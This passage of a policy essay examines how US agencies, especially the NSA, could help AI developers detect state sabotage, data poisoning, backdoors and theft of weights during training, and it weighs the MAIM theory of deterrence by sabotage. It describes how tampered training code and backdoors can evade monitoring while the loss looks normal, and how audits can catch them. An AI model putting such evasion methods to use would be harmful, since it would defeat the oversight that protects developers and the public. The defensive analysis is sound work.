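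The government has its own reasons to wait. Publicly naming the attacker may reveal how the government identified it, and the attacker can then close off that source. If the government names the wrong state, it may punish an innocent party and start a dispute that is hard to reverse. A counter-operation also risks retaliation, and it can't guarantee that stolen weights are gone, because the thief may have copies on machines that US agencies have never found.

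These responses may be more valuable for deterring the next attack than for repairing the damage from this one. Suppose sabotage is worth $500 million to a foreign state, and the US identifies the culprit one time in four. The penalty would have to cost the attacker more than

$500 million ÷ 0.25 = $2 billion

before the attack stopped being worthwhile. If better evidence raised the chance of identification to one in two, a penalty of just over $1 billion would be enough. The logs and checkpoints that a developer saves in the first hours could therefore help to deter an attack on another company, even if they don't save its own run.

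## What could the agency learn about a run, and what could it tell the developer?

A developer understands its own training run far better than the NSA could, but it seldom knows who controls a suspicious server outside its network. The NSA collects intelligence on who controls such servers, and could also notice when several companies have the same unexplained fault. It could often help most by sending a short, specific warning that the developer can check against its own records.

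### What each side can see

| Question | What the developer has | What the agency may have |
|---|---|---|
| Was this change planned? | Training schedule, code, change records | Nothing, unless the developer shares it |
| Who was involved? | Logins, badge records, staff files | Signs that a foreign service has approached someone |
| Who controls the outside server? | An address in a log | The group that rents it, and its other servers |
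| What does the attacker want? | A guess, based on which files changed | Intercepted plans or instructions |
| Has it happened elsewhere? | Whatever other companies choose to reveal | Reports from several companies |

A careful attacker may leave nothing for the NSA to intercept. US law also limits the agency's surveillance of Americans, so a disgruntled employee acting alone is mainly a problem for the employer and the FBI.

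In a hypothetical case, a software supplier updates the program that feeds data to a training cluster. The new version loads data faster, and the training loss looks normal. Once a day, the program fetches a small file from a rented server. The developer's monitoring software flags the connection, but the cluster makes many like it, and engineers assume this one is for usage statistics.

Meanwhile, NSA analysts learn that a foreign intelligence service rents that server for an operation against an American AI company. They don't know which company, because the traffic they can see comes from a cloud provider's gateway that 2,000 customers share. The developer has found the connection but sees nothing wrong with it. If the agency sends out the server's address, the developer can search its logs in minutes, find the program and compare it with the previous version.

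Suppose one unexplained connection in 10,000 is hostile, half of hostile connections go to addresses on the agency's list, and one innocent connection in 100,000 does so by coincidence. The probability that a matching connection is hostile is then

(0.0001 × 0.5) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.83

All these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often innocent connections match the list by coincidence. If one in 1,000 did, the probability would fall to about 5 per cent. Attackers rent servers from the same companies as honest businesses, and addresses pass from one customer to another, so a good warning should include the dates on which the attacker used the address.

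The developer reveals no training methods by searching its own logs. The agency takes a risk, because if the warning leaked, the attacker would know to change servers. If neither side wants to show its list of addresses, they could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries two lists have in common. Exchanging hashes of the addresses would not keep the lists secret, because there are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the most common type, and anyone could hash them all and compare the results.

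Once the developer finds the altered program, it can send the program's fingerprint to the agency, which can ask other companies to look for the same file. This could protect their training runs too.

This work needs specialists in AI training, computer intrusions and the foreign state concerned. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the agency planned to create five mission centres, starting in October, including new ones for AI, China and cyber. If the foreign state were China, these three centres would have to exchange information quickly.

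### Degrees of access

The agency can send the developer an address without access to the run. It would need some access if the developer wanted help judging evidence from inside the cluster. The table lists the kinds of access from least to most revealing.

| Access | Attacks it could help reveal | Secrets it would expose | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | None in progress; known weaknesses only | None | General security and machine learning |
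| Interviews and site visits | Weak access rules, unguarded equipment, problems that staff have noticed | Layout, staffing, some methods | Experience of running a large cluster |
| Incident reports | Attacks the developer has noticed; the same intruder at several companies | Details of the affected software | Analysis of intrusions, some knowledge of training |
| Summary telemetry | Repeated slowdowns, unusual patterns of failure | Size, timing and progress of the run | Engineers who know how normal runs vary |
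| Hashed records | Later changes to logs, code or checkpoints | Very little until the developer opens them | Cryptography, then training engineers |
| Live logs | Intrusions in progress, copying of checkpoints, unexplained restarts | Schedule, settings, many of the methods | A team on duty day and night |
| Staff inside the company | Insider tampering, and changes that never reach the logs | Potentially almost everything | Cleared engineers with experience of frontier training |

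Even a summary can give a lot away. If a report shows that 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, ran at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), a reader can calculate

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

A rival could use that figure to estimate how capable the next model will be. A safer summary would report only departures from the company's normal range, for example, that unexplained restarts had tripled.

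Live logs would show much more, but few people could interpret them. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time people, so watching six developers would take about 30. They would also need each company's current record of planned changes. The feed would add another outgoing connection in which a thief could hide stolen weights.

An officer inside the company could ask an engineer why they made a change and check the answer with the engineer's colleagues. That would help in a case like ByteDance's, where staff spent months looking for a technical fault. But the officer would also be one more person a foreign service could try to recruit, and would know enough to be a valuable target.

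Most research on outside access to training covers cases where a government suspects the developer itself of cheating. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that auditors receive anonymized reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. One version sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the calculation. This might reveal an intruder using idle chips, but it would not reveal poisoned data, because the chips would be doing declared work.

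Belfield also suggests that inspectors check chips for physical tampering. These inspections could find an added device but not a malicious line of code. Belfield expects that companies may need intelligence agencies' help to withstand attacks by states.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) review a wider range of methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, and think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. They are much less confident about the technical options. For example, they think it would probably be difficult for an inspector to work out what a chip is doing from its power use if a state wanted to deceive the inspector. Temporary access to the code would help, because it would give the inspector examples of known activity for comparison.

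They wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they covered needed years of research before they could be used. They also argue that greater access can often make up for missing technology. An American developer that wants help against a foreign attacker can offer far more access than two rival governments would allow each other, so simple methods may be enough.

### Records that the developer can open later

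Hashed records are the most promising middle option, because they protect evidence without giving the agency a copy. They could work as follows:

1. At the end of each hour, the developer's software bundles the code version, settings, data order, logs and checkpoint fingerprint.
2. It adds a long random number and hashes the bundle. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the contents and checking the guess.
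3. The developer sends only the hash to the agency, which stores it with the time of arrival.
4. If someone later suspects interference, the developer opens the records for the relevant hours. The agency hashes them again and compares the results.

At one 32-byte hash per hour, the agency would hold 2,160 hashes from a 90-day run, or about 69 kilobytes. An intruder who rewrote the logs on day 50 to hide a change made on day 20 could not alter the agency's copies of the hashes, so the edited logs would no longer match them.

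The method fails if the attacker already controlled the program that wrote the records. The developer would then honestly submit hashes of false logs. To check for this, an auditor could replay some of the hours on clean machines and compare the results. If the attacker interfered in m hours and the auditor replays a randomly chosen fraction f of the run, the chance of including at least one of those hours is about

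1 − (1 − f)^m

If an attacker interfered in 22 hours of the run, about 1 per cent of it, replaying a random 13 per cent of the hours would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. That replay would take 11.7 days of computing, or $11.7 million if the run costs $1 million a day. If the attacker interfered in only one hour, the same replay would have a 13 per cent chance of including it. Random replay is therefore too expensive as a routine check. Replay makes more sense when a login record or an intelligence warning points to particular hours.

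Replay also requires machines that all parties trust. Scher and Thiergart call for a "mutually trusted data center" and admit that rival states would find this hard to arrange. A developer and its own government should find it easier, since they could use a cleaned part of the developer's cluster. Even on trusted machines, replay would not reveal poisoned data in the declared dataset.

A separate secure processor could make the records harder to forge. Scher and Thiergart describe a design that attaches one to each AI chip, saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the work the developer declared. They estimated that one version of this untested design could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. Hashing is already a mature technique, and a developer could begin sending hashes without waiting for new hardware.

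### What the existing channels provide

No publicly known arrangement lets the NSA observe a live training run. Section 6601 leaves cooperation voluntary. The NSA describes its centre's aims as countering vulnerabilities, building partnerships with industry and promoting good security practice, none of which includes access to a developer's cluster.

Under the presidential order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may ask for a decision while a model is still in development. The developer may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

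Such tests might trigger a backdoor by luck, but they would not reveal that someone had copied a checkpoint. The order doesn't cover telemetry or training code. It also sets up a clearinghouse where the NSA, the Treasury and CISA work with companies to find and repair software flaws. That could protect the libraries a training cluster uses, but the agencies wouldn't need to see inside the cluster to do it.

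The detailed terms could go further than the order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not published it. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but did not confirm that any developer had shared an unreleased one. The article lists three forms that access could take: using a service the developer hosts, running a model on government machines, or testing the security of classified networks. All three involve using a model rather than watching its training.

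The terms of CAISI's agreements are easier to find. Slides from NIST (2026) list privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of test results, and a waiver of the usual terms of service so evaluators can try to break the safeguards. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and testing can take place in classified facilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

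The NSA belongs to TRAINS, a taskforce led by CAISI in which experts from other agencies help evaluate models. One of its goals is to pass findings to national-security agencies. The NSA can therefore learn how a model behaves without learning what happened during training.

Companies also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. NIST's *Information Sharing* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists model flaws (including poisoned data), technical signs of attacks, and dangerous abilities as the subjects the forum handles. The forum takes no part in compulsory reporting. According to the slides, joining a voluntary exchange could itself create a duty to report, which would give companies' lawyers a reason to keep them out.

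The accord that President Trump signed with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026 covers training. The companies promised to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team is to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them, and a board committee is to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord is not a law and creates neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method.

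The promise to admit outside evaluators could help a great deal against sabotage if the evaluators worked inside the company for long periods. An embedded evaluator could compare the code running on the machines with the version that staff approved, or test whether one person could change the data mixture alone. Someone who visited only to test the finished model could do neither. The accord does not specify which arrangement companies would use. It also deals mainly with models that misbehave, and the evaluator's reports go to the company's board rather than the NSA.

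In November the Justice Department announced a task force to stop foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters from compromising US AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Developers can now call it as well as CISA, the FBI, CAISSI and the NSA, so a company should decide before an incident whom to contact first.

The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, would go beyond these voluntary arrangements. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models and information about their training before release. That information would help the agency learn how training works, but it could arrive after the run had ended, too late to stop an attack on it.

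Britain divides the work in a similar way. Its National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, while its AI Security Institute tests models from within a civilian ministry. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft announced an agreement with the institute in May on testing and evaluation. The announcement concerns models and does not mention live training. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as the institute, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

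### If the agency's own files leak

An agency that collected training records from every major developer would be an obvious target. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps personnel records for the US government, disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. The government had collected all those files in one place, so the intruders could steal more than any single employer could have lost. The stolen records could help a foreign intelligence service decide which employees to approach.

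The danger from a central archive is that one breach affects everyone. If six developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing their training records in a given year, the chance that all six would lose them is

0.05⁶ = 1 in 64 million

An archive with a 2 per cent chance of a breach would raise that to about 2 per cent, even though it was better protected than any of the companies.

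Hashed records remove much of this risk. Someone who stole them would learn when a run started and stopped, but could not recover the code or settings. The agency could also read sensitive logs at the developer's office and take away only its conclusions. Neither precaution protects interview notes, which might reveal more about training methods than the logs do. The agency would need to keep these notes short, store each company's separately and delete them after a fixed period.

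The June order requires protections that address confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property when the government receives a covered model. These are the right subjects, but outsiders can't judge the protections while the framework is secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of policy advocates asked the president to publish it. The government could publish the rules on storage and deletion without revealing its classified tests.

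### One agency for defence and espionage

The NSA spies on foreign networks and helps defend American ones. If a developer showed the agency which part of a training run was easiest to corrupt without detection, the agency could use that knowledge against a laboratory abroad. Some officials might consider that an advantage, but the developer might not, since it could face retaliation for an operation it knew nothing about, and its engineers might refuse to cooperate with the agency again.

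The conflict is sharpest when American and foreign developers use the same software. If the NSA finds a flaw in a common training library, it can either help the maintainers fix it or keep it secret for use abroad. While the flaw stays secret, American runs are exposed too. The government already makes such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh the benefits of disclosing a flaw against its intelligence value. The NSA runs the process's secretariat. The process is for flaws in products, so it might not cover general knowledge such as which stage of training is most sensitive to bad data.

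A contract could restrict the information to defensive use, and the agency could store it where its offensive teams can't search. An inspector general could test this separation by planting a fictitious flaw in the defensive files and checking whether anyone on the offensive teams looked for it. The test would reveal careless sharing between databases, but it would not stop an analyst from moving to an offensive team and remembering what a developer had explained.

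A civilian agency could hold the information instead. CAISSI already has agreements with the developers, but the Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI to report to it informally. Some people thought this might bring the centre more money and influence, while critics feared political interference. Since the NSA already takes part in CAISSI's taskforce, giving CAISSI the information would protect developers only if the agreement also limited what it could pass on.

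Developers may also fear that the government will use what it learns in unrelated disputes. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. A company in that position might hesitate to show any government agency its security failures unless the contract also barred using that information in procurement decisions.

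### Warnings that engineers are not allowed to read

A classified warning is useful only if someone with a security clearance can act on it. If 5 per cent of a developer's engineers have clearances and eight engineers are on call, the chance that none of the eight is cleared is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

An executive with a security clearance could receive the warning but might not know which logs to check, and could not explain the reason for checking to the people who did know.

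The usual remedy is to give the instruction without revealing the source. In the invented case, an unclassified message with the server's address, the dates and a request to preserve any program that contacted it would be enough for the engineers to find the altered program. They don't need to know which state rented the server or how the NSA found out.

The agency could still take too long to approve that message. If approval takes ten days and the attacker changes servers every week, the developer will receive the address too late for blocking it to help. If the developer has kept its old logs, it could still search them and find the earlier connections. The agency could save time by approving a standard form in advance, so that officials only have to review the address and dates.

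Some warnings are harder to separate from their source. If only three people abroad knew about the server, any search for its address could show the attacker that one of them had talked. The agency might reasonably delay the warning to protect that person, but the developer would meanwhile continue to train on poisoned data. As a compromise, the agency could ask several companies to check a long list of addresses that included the important one. That would conceal the source better but give engineers more false leads.

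When a threat is widespread, the agency can publish its advice. In December 2026 it told the operators of national security systems to strengthen their encryption after AI companies disclosed new weaknesses, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Several of the companies publicly supported the advice. Giving this advice was easier than warning a developer about a training run would be, because the companies had found the weaknesses themselves and the government had no foreign source to hide.

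## How far should government involvement go?

The U.S. House bill that Representative LaHood introduced in June 2025 would have made the NSA identify which levels of security, "if any", require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. If the agency found any, it would also have had to analyse how the government would take part and describe a hypothetical project to build covered AI technologies "in a highly secure governmental environment".

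That description had to consider, at a minimum:

- cybersecurity and the protection of model weights;
- insider threats, including staff vetting and decisions on security clearances;
- access controls;
- counterintelligence and measures against espionage;
- emergency plans;
- any other strategies for reducing theft.

The list is almost entirely about preventing theft. It leaves out what the project would cost, whether enough researchers would join, who would decide how to use the model, and how a rival state might react.

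The bill ruled out any regulation under this clause. Even if the NSA had concluded that only the government could protect the best models, Congress would have had to pass another law to make developers change their practices. Section 6601, which AGORA reproduces, omits the whole analysis. The NSA could still study the question, but the section does not require it to.

### Four possible arrangements

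The government could advise developers, set binding rules, operate the defences around private training runs, or train the models itself. The costs in the table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Arrangement | Speed | Talent | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Little delay, because a developer can skip whatever slows it down | Little effect | Weak, with no penalty for ignoring the advice |
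| Binding security standards | Delays for audits and approvals | Vetting could exclude some foreign researchers | Clear, because an inspector can check one responsible company |
| Government-operated protection | Changes to a run may wait for officials | Many engineers may need clearances | Blurred, because company and agency can blame each other |
| Government-run project | Slow to set up, though pooled chips might later speed it up | Researchers must accept secrecy and restrictions on their lives | Depends on oversight of a largely secret programme |

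President Trump's order of June 2026 takes the voluntary approach. The best argument for it is that advice can change as quickly as training methods do, and that developers are more likely to admit a weakness if they don't fear a fine. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, object that companies racing one another will not hold back on their own. They call a light-touch approach "extremely unsafe" and doubt that it can last. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development, so they would find any milder policy inadequate. A defender of voluntary guidance could reply that the government can make the same advice a condition of its contracts, but this would affect only companies that want the contracts, and the guidance would then be binding on them.

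Belfield proposes binding standards for everyone who trains a frontier model. Under his scheme, companies would have to tell the government how they protect their training runs and weights, and the requirements would become stricter as models become more capable. A company that refused to comply could lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

Competition between developers is the strongest reason for such a law. Suppose thorough security adds 10 per cent to a 90-day run. A company that adopts it alone finishes nine days later, while its rival loses no time. If the law binds both, neither gains an advantage. The main objection is that both still lose nine days to foreign developers whom the law does not reach. But finishing nine days sooner is worth little if a foreign state can steal the finished model. Belfield also expects the burden to be small, because a threshold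 based on computing power would exempt all but a few of the richest companies.

Deciding which level of security the law should require is harder. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level 3 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. A law requiring level 5 immediately would have halted frontier training, probably for years, until companies could meet it.

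Belfield also comes close to proposing government-operated protection. He expects companies to need intelligence agencies' help at levels 4 and 5, but he does not suggest that the agencies should run a company's defences. If the government fully operated the protection, officials would guard the buildings, watch the networks and vet the staff, while the company trained the model. The government has foreign intelligence and investigative powers that no company can buy. But an intelligence agency would learn how frontier training works, and might misuse that knowledge or fail to keep it secure. The agency could reduce this risk by keeping its staff away from code and data. However, they could not then spot poisoned documents or a malicious change by an authorized engineer, so the company would still have to defend itself against insiders.

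The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended the most ambitious arrangement, a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Barnett and Scher base their version of a national project on ideas from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The main advantage of such a project is central control, because one organization could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep fewer copies of the weights. Barnett and Scher therefore rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as low, but they rate the risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of entrenched authoritarian rule as high. They also list the relative speed of private and government projects as an open research question, so a national project might not be faster.

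Belfield proposes reducing some of these risks by including allied countries and private companies. The partnership would start with a pilot project, expand if that succeeded, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that a shared project would be more legitimate than a purely American one and harder for any one government to misuse. But it would have more staff, sites and governments to protect against spies, and it still might not reassure a rival that was left out.

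### Where Washington and the developers stood in late 2026

The administration favoured speed and voluntary cooperation. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". He also wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means making an AI system act as its developers intend. A presidential memorandum on 5 June gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The White House accord in September was voluntary.

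Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to prioritize speed over security in the rules it must write for AI contractors, and suggest that Congress may have to press for a rigorous cost-benefit analysis.

Congress had not settled on one approach. The same defence act had made the NSA's guidance voluntary and the Pentagon's contractor rules binding. Neither of the two bills then pending would create a government-run project. The Senate's intelligence bill would only provide for sharing threat information with developers, while the American AI Security Act would require them to give the NSA access to their models.

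Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publicly accepted outside scrutiny of their controls when they signed the September accord, but they did not commit to a particular level of security. The accord is also poor evidence of which legal requirements they would accept, because a company may sign a voluntary accord to prepare for binding rules or to avoid them.

### The theory of deterrence by sabotage

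All four arrangements rest on the assumption that the country is safer when its training runs are better protected. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang complicate that assumption in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rival states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that could give its owner overwhelming power.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would hold back from seeking sole control of superintelligence because it would expect rivals to damage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack because the victim could destroy them in return. Its proponents argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not trust a promise never to use such weapons, so they would rather damage the project than wait.

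Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for the same reason. They expect rivals to see it as a bid for dominance and try to stop it. But in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that the danger of conflict comes from building superintelligence at all. If so, a private project could also provoke an attack, though government ownership might still increase the danger by making a military purpose more obvious.

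The theory holds only if rivals can see a dangerous project and disrupt it, and the state running the project believes they will.

**Seeing the project.** Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. He expects this to last for months and to be noticeable from outside. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that progress towards that point is gradual. A model that writes better code can also do more AI research, so a state could approach the line in small steps without ever clearly crossing it. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign spy would know less than they do.

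Other critics think the project itself could be hard to see. Wildeford and Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state might hide its data centres underground or spread the training over many sites. Jason Ross Arnold likewise argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably.

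Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a deterrent does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. The comparison only partly works, because a national blackout would be obvious within minutes, while a data centre doing automated research could look much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

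They also propose inspections and checks on where chips are. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to threaten sabotage, but would have to threaten sabotage to get them. Ordinary espionage could provide the initial information, though a state relying on it might attack a harmless project by mistake.

**Disrupting the project.** Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger case here. They argue that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that most AI developers have "remarkably lax" security, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

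MIRI doubts that any of this would stop a determined state. Developers can restore a checkpoint saved before the sabotage. Even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises the essay describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

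Suppose that four times during a 90-day run, sabotage forces a developer to repeat ten days of work. The run would take 130 days, a serious delay, but the developer would still get its model. To stop the run completely, the attacker would have to ruin work as fast as the machines did it. Barnett and Scher point out that this could become harder over time, because the victim can repair each weakness once an attacker has used it.

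MIRI may overestimate how quickly developers would notice interference, though. It assumes they probably would, because they track a model's performance closely during training, but experiments on faulty chips and hidden backdoors show that the weights can go wrong while the loss looks normal. Still, a secret attack does not deter anyone until the victim discovers it. A state that wants its sabotage to serve as a warning has to make the damage noticeable, and the victim can then start repairing it.

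Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state would dare to carry out the threatened sabotage. They note that a 2018 US policy document left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war, and American leaders might expect them to. Hendrycks and Khoja would reduce the risk with an escalation ladder, a series of steps that begins with minor interference and gives the other side chances to stop.

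Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make a different objection. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and so does a state whose project is sabotaged. The threat may therefore give it little reason to stop. In simplified form, the state continues if

(1 − p) × G > C + p × L

where p is the chance that sabotage ruins the project, G is the value of success, C is the remaining cost of the project and L is any further harm that the attacker inflicts. Suppose success is worth $1 trillion and the remaining work costs $100 billion. If the attacker threatens only the project, L is zero and the state continues unless sabotage has at least a 90 per cent chance of working. If the attacker also threatens $500 billion of damage elsewhere, a 60 per cent chance is enough to make the state stop.

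These figures are invented, but they show why a threat against the project alone may be too weak. MIRI reaches the same conclusion and warns that threats against other targets would make escalation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the state continues. The state might choose safer methods than an intelligence recursion, and it would have to spend money on defence that it could have spent on research. If it rejected all talks and inspections, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

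Visibility is the weakest of the three premises, because the other two depend on it. A state that cannot tell what a rival is training does not know when to attack, and its threats will either come too late or cover ordinary commercial work. Mazarr and his colleagues fear that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### How much protection would be too much?

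Barnett and Scher explain that the theory requires security strong enough to keep AI from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage one another's projects. On RAND's scale, that means roughly level 3 but well short of level 5.

Section 6601 directs the NSA to work towards the opposite outcome by requiring it to produce guidance that helps defend AI from theft and sabotage by states. If the guidance worked perfectly, foreign governments could no longer disrupt an American project by hacking it, which would remove one of the main threats that MAIM relies on. But developers who left their runs open to sabotage would often leave them open to theft as well, because an intruder who can alter training code may also be able to copy a checkpoint.

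One reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article treats such theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft may have that effect on the balance between them, but each state that steals the weights becomes another place from which criminals could steal them, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns against letting dangerous AI spread to criminals.

The conflict may be limited in practice, because perfect protection is a long way off. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that any company could keep its secrets from a superpower. If they are right, the NSA could help developers keep out criminals and catch more spies without making them secure against a determined state. The conflict becomes serious only as developers approach level 5.

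A developer could also protect its weights without protecting the whole project. Encryption and limits on outgoing traffic make theft harder, but they don't stop a missile or a cut power line, so rivals who could no longer steal the model would still have a deterrent. Unfortunately, good cybersecurity would also remove the mildest forms of sabotage and leave the violent ones. Barnett and Scher want an escalation ladder without large jumps in severity, but if a foreign government could no longer quietly corrupt a training run, its first effective step might be an attack on an occupied building.

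Some researchers at RAND would rather make AI projects hard to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to strike each other's projects, while each disperses and hardens its own and keeps up with the other's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on Cold War measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, and also aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Strong protection for training runs fits both proposals. But Hendrycks and Khoja fear that secret, heavily defended projects would cause panic and escalation.

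The two sides disagree mainly about how suddenly AI could give one state a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. In that case, no single training run would be worth a war, and protecting runs would do little to frighten anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into total dominance. A rival that agreed with them would have good reason to fear a run it could neither inspect nor disrupt.

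A government-run project would make this problem worse than the other arrangements would. The secrecy and physical barriers that kept out spies would also hide any evidence that the project was harmless, and a rival could reasonably assume it had a military purpose. Inspections might help if they could show what a run was for without revealing the weights or training methods, but most of the techniques for doing this still need years of research. Until they are ready, the government would have to either let foreign inspectors near its secrets or ask its rivals to trust it.
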